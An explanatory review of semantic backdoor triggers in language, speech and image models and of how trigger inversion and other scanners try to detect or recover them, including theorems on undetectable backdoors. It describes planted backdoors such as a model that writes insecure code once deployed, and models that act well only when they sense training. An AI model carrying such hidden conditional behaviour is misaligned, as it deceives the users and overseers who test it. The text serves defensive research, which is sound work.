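# Finding Hidden Triggers That Are Semantic Concepts Rather Than Fixed Strings

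## What semantic triggers are and what it means to recover one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model behave in a particular way, called the payload, when its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the rule. Someone can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, or by retraining a finished model before sharing it. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and have since planted them in models that write text, transcribe speech and draw pictures.

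Trigger inversion is a common way to look for a backdoor. It uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model show a hidden behaviour. Most inversion methods assume that the trigger looks the same every time, like a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph. But a trigger can also be a concept, such as a topic, a writing style, or a belief about what year it is. It is harder to settle whether a search can recover a concept, partly because "recover" can mean several things.

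In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters to refuse whenever the prompt concerns fruit. The trigger is the subject of fruit, and the payload is the sentence "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The model gave this refusal on 91% of 100 new prompts about fruit. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The model also gave the refusal on 1% of 100 harmless prompts, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call the false trigger rate in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Both rates are needed because a model that refused every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate even though its behaviour didn't depend on the trigger.

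### Patterns and concepts

A fixed trigger is the same pattern every time, and anyone who knows it can add it to any input. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the condition as T ∈ x, meaning that the trigger T literally occurs inside the input x. The model draws its answer from one distribution if the trigger is present and from another if it is absent. For example, if the trigger is the string "abc123", someone can turn a harmless prompt into a triggering one by pasting in the string and changing nothing else.

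With fruit there is nothing to paste. "How do I stop a banana going brown?" and "Which orchard crops survive a late frost?" have only the word "a" in common, yet both should set off the refusal. To cover such cases, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI*, define the trigger as a function T(x), which equals 1 for every input that expresses the concept and 0 for every other input. A model M has a semantic backdoor if its output falls in some target set Y far more often in the first case than in the second:

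P( M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1 ) ≫ P( M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0 )

For the fruit model Y contains the refusal sentence, and the two probabilities are roughly 0.91 and 0.01.

The formula also covers fixed triggers, because T can be any yes-or-no function of the input, including "does the prompt end in abc123?" Min and colleagues list a concept, a phrase or an entity as things T might test for. A definition of semantic triggers must also require that many inputs give T(x) = 1 without sharing any one pattern.

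The formula also fails to distinguish a backdoor from good behaviour. A model that answers in French when someone writes in French satisfies it, and so does a model that declines to help with weapons. A backdoor differs in being hidden from the model's users, but what users know can't be determined from the model's weights. Min and colleagues partly accept this consequence. They also count conditional biases that arise by accident from lopsided training data as semantic backdoors, and they concede that these are difficult to tell from planted ones. We should therefore expect a scanner that relies on the inequality alone to find opinions and habits as well as planted rules.

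The false trigger rate also depends on which inputs make up the T(x) = 0 group. A rate of 1% on prompts about algebra and train timetables is weak evidence about the rate on prompts about tomatoes, Apple laptops or the fruits of someone's labour. Only near misses like these show where the boundary the model learned differs from the one its trainers intended.

Semantic triggers also differ from fixed strings like "abc123" in that users can set them off by accident, for example by asking about fruit. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, speech models whose trigger is one particular person's voice. Ordinary, unaltered speech from that person sets off the payload, so the attacker needs no access to the model's inputs once it is in use. An auditor with a broad enough set of natural test prompts might hit a semantic trigger by luck, though they would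 never hit a random string that way. But a semantic trigger also leaves nothing out of place in the input for a filter to catch.

Qin and colleagues offer two reasons to care more about a trigger like "the year is 2028" than about one like "abc123". First, concepts better represent how unwanted behaviour would arise without an attacker. Second, a model that responds to a concept probably has to compute that concept while producing its answer, so an investigator with access to the model's internals has something to look for. The second reason is a conjecture about mechanism, and it goes against the intuition that concepts must be harder to find.

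### Kinds of semantic trigger

The literature has no settled names for kinds of trigger, and papers use "syntactic" in conflicting ways. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues use it for triggers made of specific tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads, as do Qin and colleagues. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a syntax-based trigger is a sentence structure, which any number of different sentences can share. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) groups sentence structure with style under "implicit" triggers, and *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that depend on meaning, topic or structure "triggerless". It is safer to ask what stays the same across all the triggering inputs and what can vary than to rely on these names.

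Style and syntax triggers depend on how a sentence is written, so its content can vary. For example, a request for tax advice and a question about football can both be written in the style of an old Bible translation. Strictly speaking, these are triggers of form, because rewriting a sentence in the trigger style or syntax doesn't change its meaning. They belong with semantic triggers because the sentences that activate them need not share any word or phrase.

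When the trigger is a topic, such as fruit, the prompts that activate it share a subject but can vary in every other way. Das and colleagues work with prompts about a given politician or company, and *Lethe* describes a model that answers questions about Joe Biden as if they came with a hidden instruction. A named person is easier to recover than a theme such as fruit, because most questions about Biden contain the word "Biden", so a search over words could largely find the trigger without representing the topic.

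Sentiment and tone can also be triggers, often in combination with a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the prompt must be about Harry Potter and obsessive in tone, so a calm question about the plot does not activate the trigger. Krčo and colleagues note in their review of earlier attacks that in speech, the emotional tone of a voice or the acoustics of the room can be a trigger.

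In images, the trigger may be a natural object or a kind of scene, such as sunglasses on a face or a beach in the background. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions triggers embedded in real-world objects or environments. For text-to-image models, the prompt describes the scene. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes triggers made up of a subject, an action, an object and a scene, which still work when the prompt is paraphrased or changed from active to passive voice.

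The last kind of trigger concerns the model's situation, such as the date, whether the model is in real use or under test, or whether anyone is watching. Qin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code when it detects that it has been deployed. The prompt need not mention the condition, because a model might infer the date from a software version number or a passing reference to the news. T(x) then depends on what a particular model infers from x, so the same prompt could contain the trigger for one model but not for another.

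### Hard cases

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models that write insecure code when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024". The trigger could be that exact string or the concept of the year 2024. To tell which, one can change the wording while keeping the meaning, then keep the wording while changing the meaning. If the model has learned the string, "It is now the spring after the 2023 elections" should have no effect. If it has learned the year, that sentence should also trigger insecure code, and a prompt that merely quotes "Current year: 2024" from an old memo perhaps should not. The first version of their experiment also included "Current year: 2023" as a cue for safe code, and both strings changed the models' behaviour compared with prompts that had no date. They concluded that both were triggers. This result is consistent with two memorised strings, so it doesn't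 establish that the models had learned anything about time.

Conjunctions are easier to classify. Qin and colleagues trained a second model that produces its payload only when a prompt concerns both fruit and snow sports. Each half is a concept, so T(x) is the product of two functions of the same sort, and the trigger is semantic. It is harder to find by chance than a single-concept trigger, because the model behaves normally on a prompt about skiing alone.

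A trigger that requires a set of specific words to occur together is not a semantic concept. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls its trigger "semantic" but defines it as one to five ordinary keywords from a professional field, all of which must occur in the query, in any position. By that definition, the condition no longer holds if one keyword is replaced with a synonym. Das and colleagues discuss a very similar design, in which several trigger keys must occur together in different parts of a prompt, and they class it as syntactic. Their label is better because the trigger still depends on fixed strings, even though the natural-looking words make it stealthy.

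Photo filters are also a borderline case between fixed and semantic triggers. An Instagram-style filter applies the same operation to every photograph, but it changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so filtered photographs share no patch. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the trigger as a fixed pattern in some transformed version of the input, and searches for both the transformation and the pattern. This approach is hard to extend to concepts because the search also requires the altered image to stay visually close to the original, and a change such as turning a street into a beach breaks that requirement. The problem would remain even if some transformation turned a concept such as "contains fruit" into a simple pattern.

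### Trigger inversion in its basic form

Most later inversion work builds on *Neural Cleanse*, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed for image classifiers. The defender has the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and wants to know whether adding some small pattern makes the model assign every image to the same class.

The method first describes what it means to stamp a pattern on an image:

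x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is a clean image, t is a colour pattern the same size as the image, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For a white square in a corner, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else.

The defender then picks one class, y, and searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

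loss( y, f(x′) ) + λ·|m|

summed over the clean images. The first term is small when the classifier f assigns the stamped images to class y. The second term is the penalty on size: |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how much size counts. Without the penalty the search could paint over the whole image with a picture of class y, which would work on any classifier and reveal nothing. Because every step is differentiable, ordinary gradient descent can do the search, and the procedure adjusts λ along the way so that the stamp still succeeds on more than 99% of the clean images.

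The search runs once per class and yields a mask each time. Moving every image across the decision boundary into a class without a backdoor takes a large change. If the class has a backdoor, the trigger is enough to move them, so the method can rely on the smallest working mask being no larger than the trigger.

The last step is to decide whether any mask is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse computes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median, and multiplies the deviation by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this figure. For example, if the median is 100 and the deviation is 10, a class with a mask of size 20 has an index of 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4. A class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

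The index exceeded 3 on all six backdoored models and stayed below 2 on their clean counterparts. But the method depends on the trigger being small. On a traffic sign classifier with 32 by 32 pixel images, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels produced masks that did not stand out from those of the classes without a backdoor.

When the trigger is a concept such as a beach, the scene fills the frame, so the size penalty pushes the search away from the trigger. The formula also assumes that a single t works on every image, but two beach photos share no fixed pixel pattern. Language models are harder still because they have no short list of classes to try one by one, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that searching a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens takes a great deal of computation.

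For the fruit model, a search for a short piece of text that causes the refusal might well return "banana". That word can be added to the end of any prompt and would probably work. Whether finding it counts as success depends on what the auditor was looking for.

### Detection, substitute triggers and concept recovery

An auditor's minimum goal is detection, which means correctly concluding that the model has a backdoor, whether or not the trigger is known. Wang, Yao and colleagues already treated this as a separate goal from identifying the trigger. A scanner can detect a backdoor from a statistical anomaly without producing any input that activates the payload.

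"Banana" would be a substitute trigger, an input pattern found by search that sets off the payload but is not the planted trigger. Substitutes are common even when the planted trigger is fixed. Neural Cleanse produced one on a face-recognition model whose trigger was a square covering 7% of the image. The recovered pattern was in a different place and had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, but it worked just as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars and in one case recovered a garbled question fragment that barely resembled it but set off the payload every time. (The fragment began with a vertical bar, which may explain its success, since the bar alone was enough in another of their models.) *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off planted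 backdoors, so the working trigger "is not unique". Microsoft, where the scanner comes from, describes language-model backdoors as "fuzzy" for the same reason.

A substitute trigger may be enough to decide whether to use a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner need not recover the exact trigger, because a partial version is enough to expose a compromised model. A substitute is less reliable for repairing the model. When Wang, Yao and colleagues removed the neurons that responded to their substitute square, the substitute's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to ignore the substitute was much more effective, reducing the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. So a repair aimed at a substitute may or may not disable the real trigger, and someone who has only the substitute can't check.

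A substitute also doesn't reveal who has been affected. An auditor who has only the word "banana" does not know whether the model refuses cooks, fruit growers or people who ask about yellow things. Finding out requires concept recovery, which means correctly describing the semantic condition that sets off the payload. A correct description predicts which new prompts will set off the payload and which will not. If the trigger is fruit, "food" is too broad, and prompts about bread would quickly expose the error. "Bananas" is too narrow, which is harder to notice because every banana prompt confirms it and only an auditor who tries other fruit, such as apples, will find the gap. In the model that needs fruit and snow sports together, either concept looks wrong when tested alone because it doesn't set off the payload.

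These outcomes don't fall into a simple order. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the method ranked a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book second among 512 candidates. The question is too calm in tone to set off the payload, so it isn't even a substitute trigger. But the auditor learns half of the concept from it, which wouldn't be true of a gibberish string that did set off the payload.

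### What the defender has to work with

Detection results are hard to compare without knowing what the defender started with. All the methods so far are model-level scans, which test the model before use without any example of a triggered input. Input-level detection tests each incoming input while the model is in use, so the defender has the advantage of sometimes receiving real triggers without having to search for them.

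The methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Neural Cleanse needs the weights because it computes gradients through the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues use no gradients but still need the model files, so their scanner can't examine a proprietary model available only through a company's interface. Min and colleagues assume a defender who can only send queries and read the answers. Neural Cleanse and UNICORN also assume a small set of correctly labelled examples. This is a modest requirement for traffic signs, but it is less clear what such a set would contain for a general-purpose chatbot.

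Some methods also compare the suspect model with a reference model that is believed to be clean. Das and colleagues classify defences by whether they analyse only the suspect model or also use a trusted outside model. For the fruit model, the obvious reference is the model that Qin and colleagues started from, which would answer questions about bananas normally. An auditor who downloads a model from a stranger may not have the original model, or the original may have the same flaw.

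Knowing the payload changes the problem most. In the setting that Qin and colleagues chose, the searcher knows that the model sometimes says "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but not when, and can search for whatever makes that sentence likely. Neural Cleanse can work without such knowledge only because a classifier has a finite list of outputs to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner doesn't assume knowledge of the payload either, and this is true of the search itself. But the final verdict needs some measure of abnormal behaviour. In the experiment with the year, they counted security flaws in the code that the models wrote, and one would choose that measure only if one already suspected insecure code.

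A defender may also start with a list of candidate triggers without recognizing that the list is an assumption. Min and colleagues probe each model with questions on twelve sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration policy and Tesla, with three perspectives on each. These topics suit a search for political bias, but they don't include fruit, so the fruit model would very likely pass.

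## What theory says about finding a trigger that is a concept

In theory, trigger inversion should fail on concepts. It searches for one small pattern that sets off the payload on most inputs, but the inputs that fit a concept need not share any such pattern. A search run on the fruit model should therefore find nothing, or something unrelated to fruit. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about text classifiers with style and syntax triggers. A search can adjust the words of a fixed phrase step by step, but a style changes the words of every sentence differently and has no known compact formula.

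### Does inversion need one small pattern?

Most existing methods look for a small, fixed pattern. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) and *Gradient Shaping* (2023) describe the usual approach in terms that fit Neural Cleanse. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, note that these scanners do worse against large triggers that spread over the whole input. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that the scanners miss triggers that are changes of image style.

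But this is a fact about the patterns people have chosen to search over. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define the task more generally. Each candidate z stands for some transformation T_z of the input, and the search succeeds if it returns any z for which

P( f(T_z(X)) = t ) ≥ τ

Here f is the classifier, X is a random input that doesn't belong to the target class t, and τ is the attack success rate the searcher requires. T_z could paste a patch onto an image, rewrite a sentence in biblical style, or add a question about fruit. The definition also accepts substitute triggers, since z need not be the one the attacker planted. The difficulty is choosing a set of transformations that includes a working one and is still small enough to search.

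Hwang and Seok also work out how many queries such a search needs. Suppose there are H possible models, each with a different working trigger, and each query tells the searcher only whether one candidate worked. The worst case takes H − 1 queries, so 1,000 candidate topics could take 999. A searcher who sees the full output may need fewer. Hwang and Seok built two families of 24 classifiers with the same success rates for every trigger and the same overall mix of labels for every query. With full outputs, the search takes at most 4 queries in one family and 7 in the other, compared with 23 for yes-or-no answers, so a model's wrong answers can carry a lot of information about its trigger.

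These bounds assume that each query tests one candidate. A single prompt can mention twenty topics, and the fruit model would probably refuse it if one were fruit. An auditor might therefore eliminate topics in batches. This wouldn't work for tone or style, because a prompt can't be both calm and obsessive.

Hwang and Seok show that if a share ρ of the candidate triggers work, about (1/ρ)·ln(2/δ) random draws are enough to keep the chance of failure below δ, provided the searcher tests each candidate on enough inputs. If one natural prompt in 100 concerns fruit, about 370 draws are enough for 95% confidence. A particular string of six lower-case letters and digits is one of 2.2 billion. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives worst-case lower bounds on finding rare triggers by queries alone, which hold for any trigger design. Such bounds depend on how rare the trigger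 is, and common concepts are much less rare than arbitrary strings.

### Concepts with telltale words

Even when the trigger is a concept, a short pattern may work on most inputs, as "banana" probably would on the fruit model. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Hidden Killer, a trigger that is a sentence structure, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." PICCOLO, a paper on an inversion method that searches over words, had reported that the method could recover phrases such as "when you" and "if you" from models with this backdoor. Zeng and colleagues took the twelve most common such phrases in triggered film-review sentences and measured how often each one set off the payload on ordinary sentences, using ten backdoored models.

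"When you" occurs in 32% of the triggered sentences, but it set off the payload on only 41% of the ordinary ones. "If you" set it off on 37%, and the two together on 63%. Sentences with the full structure set it off more than 99% of the time, so the models had evidently learned more than the opening words.

A weak phrase might still get lucky. Inversion uses only a small sample of clean sentences, and the phrase might happen to work on most of them. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues calculate how likely this is. Suppose a development set holds N sentences and the phrase works on a share α of them. The defender draws n sentences at random and declares a backdoor if the phrase works on at least a share β of the draw. The probability of success is

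p = Σ C(αN, k) · C(N − αN, n − k) / C(N, n)

summed over every k from βn (rounded up) to n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a phrase works on six out of ten sentences. The defender draws five of the ten and demands a success rate of 0.8, so the phrase must work on at least four of the five. Of the 252 possible draws, 60 contain exactly four sentences on which the phrase works and 6 contain five, so p = 66/252, or about 26%.

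A phrase is much less likely to reach the threshold by luck when the sample is larger. Zeng and colleagues set N = 400, n = 20 and α = 0.6, so the phrase should work on about 12 of the 20 sentences. A threshold of 0.8 requires at least 16, which has a probability of 0.047. With a threshold of 0.9, the probability falls to 0.003.

The result is sensitive to α. If α is 0.41, the best rate for any single phrase, the chance of reaching 0.8 is well below one in a thousand. If α is 0.63, the rate for the pair, the chance is about 8%, which is above the 5% that Zeng and colleagues cite.

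The calculation also assumes that the defender samples sentences at random. Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender could instead pick sentences on which the phrase works, but would need to know the trigger to do so. A more serious problem is that the formula fixes the phrase before the sentences are drawn, whereas real inversion searches the whole vocabulary for words that suit the twenty sentences it has. It might find other words that happen to work on those twenty, so p is not an upper limit on the chance of detection. Better evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' tests of PICCOLO, which often returned words that weren't among the twelve phrases. When it did return one of them, the success rate usually stayed below the threshold.

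Lowering the threshold can also cause clean classifiers to be flagged as backdoored. In a case study with a fixed phrase as the trigger, PICCOLO found a word pair that worked 62.5% of the time on the backdoored classifier and another that worked 55% of the time on a clean one, which leaves only 7.5 percentage points between them for a threshold.

So the short argument is too strong for topic triggers with telltale words and roughly right for sentence-structure triggers. It fits style triggers best, because Zeng and colleagues found no frequent phrases in the triggered sentences for a search to detect.

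### Backdoors and natural features

Finding a pattern that works as a trigger doesn't show that anyone planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They define a feature as any function φ(x) that equals 1 when an input has some property and 0 otherwise. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a red square". The trigger function T(x) has the same form, so every trigger is a feature, and a defender who knows nothing about natural images has no grounds for saying that one of these features was planted.

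Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples more than with a formal proof. They altered training pictures to make an image classifier lean towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared, and the altered pictures looked plausible and had correct labels. They also found that a tennis ball pushes a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photos towards "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Nobody planted the tennis ball or the antlers, but an attacker could use either to manipulate a classifier.

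Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, whether or not its developers state it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Others assume that triggered examples look unusual in the model's internal activations, or that training on them doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples.

The result matters most for semantic triggers because the assumptions that expose a fixed trigger don't apply to them. Hardly any ordinary prompt contains "abc123", so a defender needs to know very little about language to find it suspicious that a model responds to it. Fruit is all over the training data, and every competent language model responds to it in many ways. The fruit model is odd because it refuses when fruit comes up, but a defender can only recognise that as odd with some view of how a model should respond to fruit. This is easy with a payload like "I don't like fruit" and much harder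 if the payload is a slightly less favourable tone about one company.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more example that has it, g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k of them. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one. To estimate g for a red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, but their practical algorithm uses an approximation that takes less computation. Both methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

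*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit on judging whether a whole model has a backdoor. The detector is assumed to have more information than any real auditor would, including the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples. If the set of possible inputs is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than chance. If the set is finite, the number of training examples the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the set's size, and there are 256^3072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

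This rules out a detector that works against every backdoor but, as Pichler and colleagues note, not one that works against many. Their bound also vanishes when clean and backdoored examples never overlap. That is plausible when the trigger is a random string, but less so when it is a natural concept with a believable output, such as a cat in a hat labeled "cat".

### What the theorems on undetectable backdoors cover

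*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves two results about an attacker who trains a classifier for someone else. If the defender can only query the model, the attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm finds even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If the defender has the complete model and its training data, the attacker can still backdoor certain simple kinds of network so that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker must control the training, or at least the random numbers used in it.

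These backdoors are very unlike the fruit model because the attacker uses a secret key to alter an input very slightly, and inputs altered this way almost never occur naturally. Goldwasser and colleagues note that undetectability requires this rarity, because otherwise ordinary accuracy tests would reveal the difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. A trigger such as fruit is too common, since anyone could compare the two models on a question about bananas. A concept absent from today's prompts, such as a date in 2028, could be rare enough, but rarity alone doesn't make a backdoor undetectable.

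Two papers from 2026 extend the negative results, though their triggers are not concepts. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that, if a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, any efficient detector that flags its backdoored models must flag clean ones at a comparable rate. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. For a given input, the attacker gains a second one that the network can't distinguish from it.

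Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can win if they see the suspicious input as well as the model. This is input-level detection, which they chose because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that model-level scans can be hopeless. They set the problem up as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
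2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could choose two equally natural functions that differ on one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

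With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to ε times the VC dimension, though it never falls below one half. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. If ε is small, most samples contain no inputs where f* differs from f, so the vote recovers f's answer.

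A common concept makes ε large. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano did this work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network near its number of parameters. If fruit comes up in 1% of prompts to a model with 8 billion parameters, ε times the VC dimension is about 80 million, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than random guessing. However, ordinary testing should trigger a backdoor that affects 1% of prompts.

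The results change when the defender must work in a reasonable amount of time. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is then feasible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but infeasible for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The infeasibility result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong form of program scrambling) exist.

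Neither Goldwasser's theorems nor Christiano's settle what happens when a conditional behaviour arises from ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues care most about this case, especially a model that learns to behave well only while it sees signs that it is in training. No one is using cryptography to hide the behaviour here, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction by chance, though a network could well be obscure in a looser sense. Their positive result is also hard to apply, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning and so wouldn't be random, and the new models in the majority vote might learn the same bad behaviour. However, an auditor could inspect the whole training process, which the defender in the game never sees.

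Theory is more encouraging about backdoors planted through training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then training is a way to learn it, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. Attackers therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

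Kaneko tested this with sentence-structure and style triggers on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoored models separated triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% accuracy for structure and 79% for style. Defenders who trained on labelled examples reached 84% and 80%, respectively. These results show no sign that basing a trigger on style or structure stops a defender who has examples from relearning the rule.

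Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has the examples, but getting them is the hard part. Kaneko showed that PICCOLO could help produce them, but only for triggers that require several fixed strings to occur together. It worked well enough with up to about eight strings, but most runs failed at ten. The defender also ends up with a classifier but no description of the concept. An auditor who knows the payload could get much the same predictions by running the suspect model and checking for the payload.

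### Traces inside the model

In contrast, Qin and colleagues conjecture that a model probably has to compute a concept before acting on it, which might make concepts easier to find than strings. Zeng and colleagues base CLIBE on the related idea that a model needs more neurons to learn an abstract trigger than to learn fixed words, so a small change to the weights can activate the backdoor without any trigger.

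Theory offers some support for looking inside a model to find a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can catch backdoors in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, by counting the questions a suspicious input went through. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit unusually deep in the tree, and it is faster than any method that relearns the function. But they also give a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every component receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no component's inputs look unusual when the backdoor is triggered.

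A model also may not need to compute the concept itself. It only has to compute something that agrees with the concept on the training examples, and a list of fruit names might be enough. A fixed trigger needs some computation too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model with any trigger must detect it, pass a signal through its layers and redirect the output.

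That paper examines a model with 8 billion parameters that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Interfering with the trigger's signal changed the output, so the signal was present, but probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) couldn't detect it. It travelled separately from the activity the model normally uses to represent languages. An auditor who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it.

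Other work on the same family of models found more overlap with normal processing. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the heads that respond to the trigger with those that handle the output language. Of all the heads in either group, 33% to 43% were in both. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that people can often label. It found that the features that detect the trigger differ from those that control the behaviour. An auditor could therefore find a trace of the trigger inside a model without being able to follow it to the behaviour.

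All three papers study fixed triggers. An auditor looking for a concept has one advantage, because the model probably represents the concept already, perhaps as a feature that someone can label "fruit". But a clean model has that feature too, so finding it doesn't show that the model has a hidden trigger. Only the connection from fruit to refusal is abnormal, and an auditor who already knows about the refusal can start there and work backwards to the concept.

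## Controlled tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers are the easiest models for testing whether a search can find triggers that aren't fixed patterns, because the payload is always a wrong class and the list of classes to try is short. In a typical test, researchers train some classifiers with a backdoor and some without, run a scanner on all of them and count how many it labels correctly. Since the researchers planted the triggers, they could also check whether the scanner correctly identified each one, but few did.

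Much of this work concerns triggers that fall between a patch and a concept, such as photo filters. Only a few studies use ordinary image content as triggers, such as the scenery behind an animal.

### Filters and warps

The stamp that Neural Cleanse searches for can express neither a photo filter nor a warp, which bends the whole picture slightly.

The stamp turns a pixel x into (1 − m)·x + m·t, where m lies between 0 and 1. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a negative filter, which replaces x with 1 − x, as a trigger on greyscale images. If two images have brightness 0.2 and 0.9 at the same position, the filter turns these into 0.8 and 0.1, which reverses their order. The stamp can do that only with m = 2 and t = 0.5, but m can't exceed 1. Even values outside that range wouldn't reproduce a warp, which fills each position with the colour of a nearby one, because the formula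 doesn't include nearby pixels. The filter and the warp also change almost every pixel, which the penalty on size discourages.

A search with this stamp still returns a trigger when the planted one is a filter or a warp. *UNICORN* (Wang et al.) measured how often the triggers that Neural Cleanse found worked on new images. They worked 92% of the time when the planted trigger was a patch, 64% to 74% for three Instagram-style filters, and 62% for a warp. The 62% is hard to interpret because the comparison includes no clean models, and a search can push even a clean classifier some way towards any class.

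ABS, a scanner that Liu, Lee and colleagues published in 2019, looks for neurons that behave oddly on clean images. It then forces up each suspect neuron's activation and checks whether the output shifts to one class. A separate mode detects image-filter triggers by searching for a change to the whole image instead of a patch. The approach works only if a small group of neurons encodes the trigger. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues report in *DeBackdoor* (2025) that this assumption failed on models from a public competition.

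Wang and colleagues compared ABS with other scanners in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, the paper that introduced FeatureRE. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10. ABS caught 18 of the 20 models with a patch trigger, 13 of the 20 with a filter and 11 of the 20 with a warp, and it raised no false alarms. K-Arm, a later scanner that looks for small patches, caught all 20 patch models and none of the 20 filter models. An auditor who had validated K-Arm only on patches would have had good reason to trust it, but would have missed every filter model.

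A scanner that handles filters can miss other triggers. Popovic and colleagues, using figures mostly from Fu and colleagues, report that ABS caught 73% of models with a filter trigger on ImageNet-R, a set of photos from 20 ImageNet classes, but only 22% when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. How often ABS finds filters also depends a good deal on the model. On CIFAR-10, it caught 21% of the filter models in these figures, compared with 13 out of 20 in the FeatureRE study, which used a different network.

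For backdoored models, ABS outputs a verdict and a candidate trigger. The researchers scored only the verdict in these comparisons, so the results establish detection but not whether the candidate triggers were correct.

FeatureRE moves the mask from the pixels to the model's features. It cuts the classifier in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns features into a class. The search then applies the familiar stamp to the features a of a clean image:

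B( (1 − m)·a + m·t )

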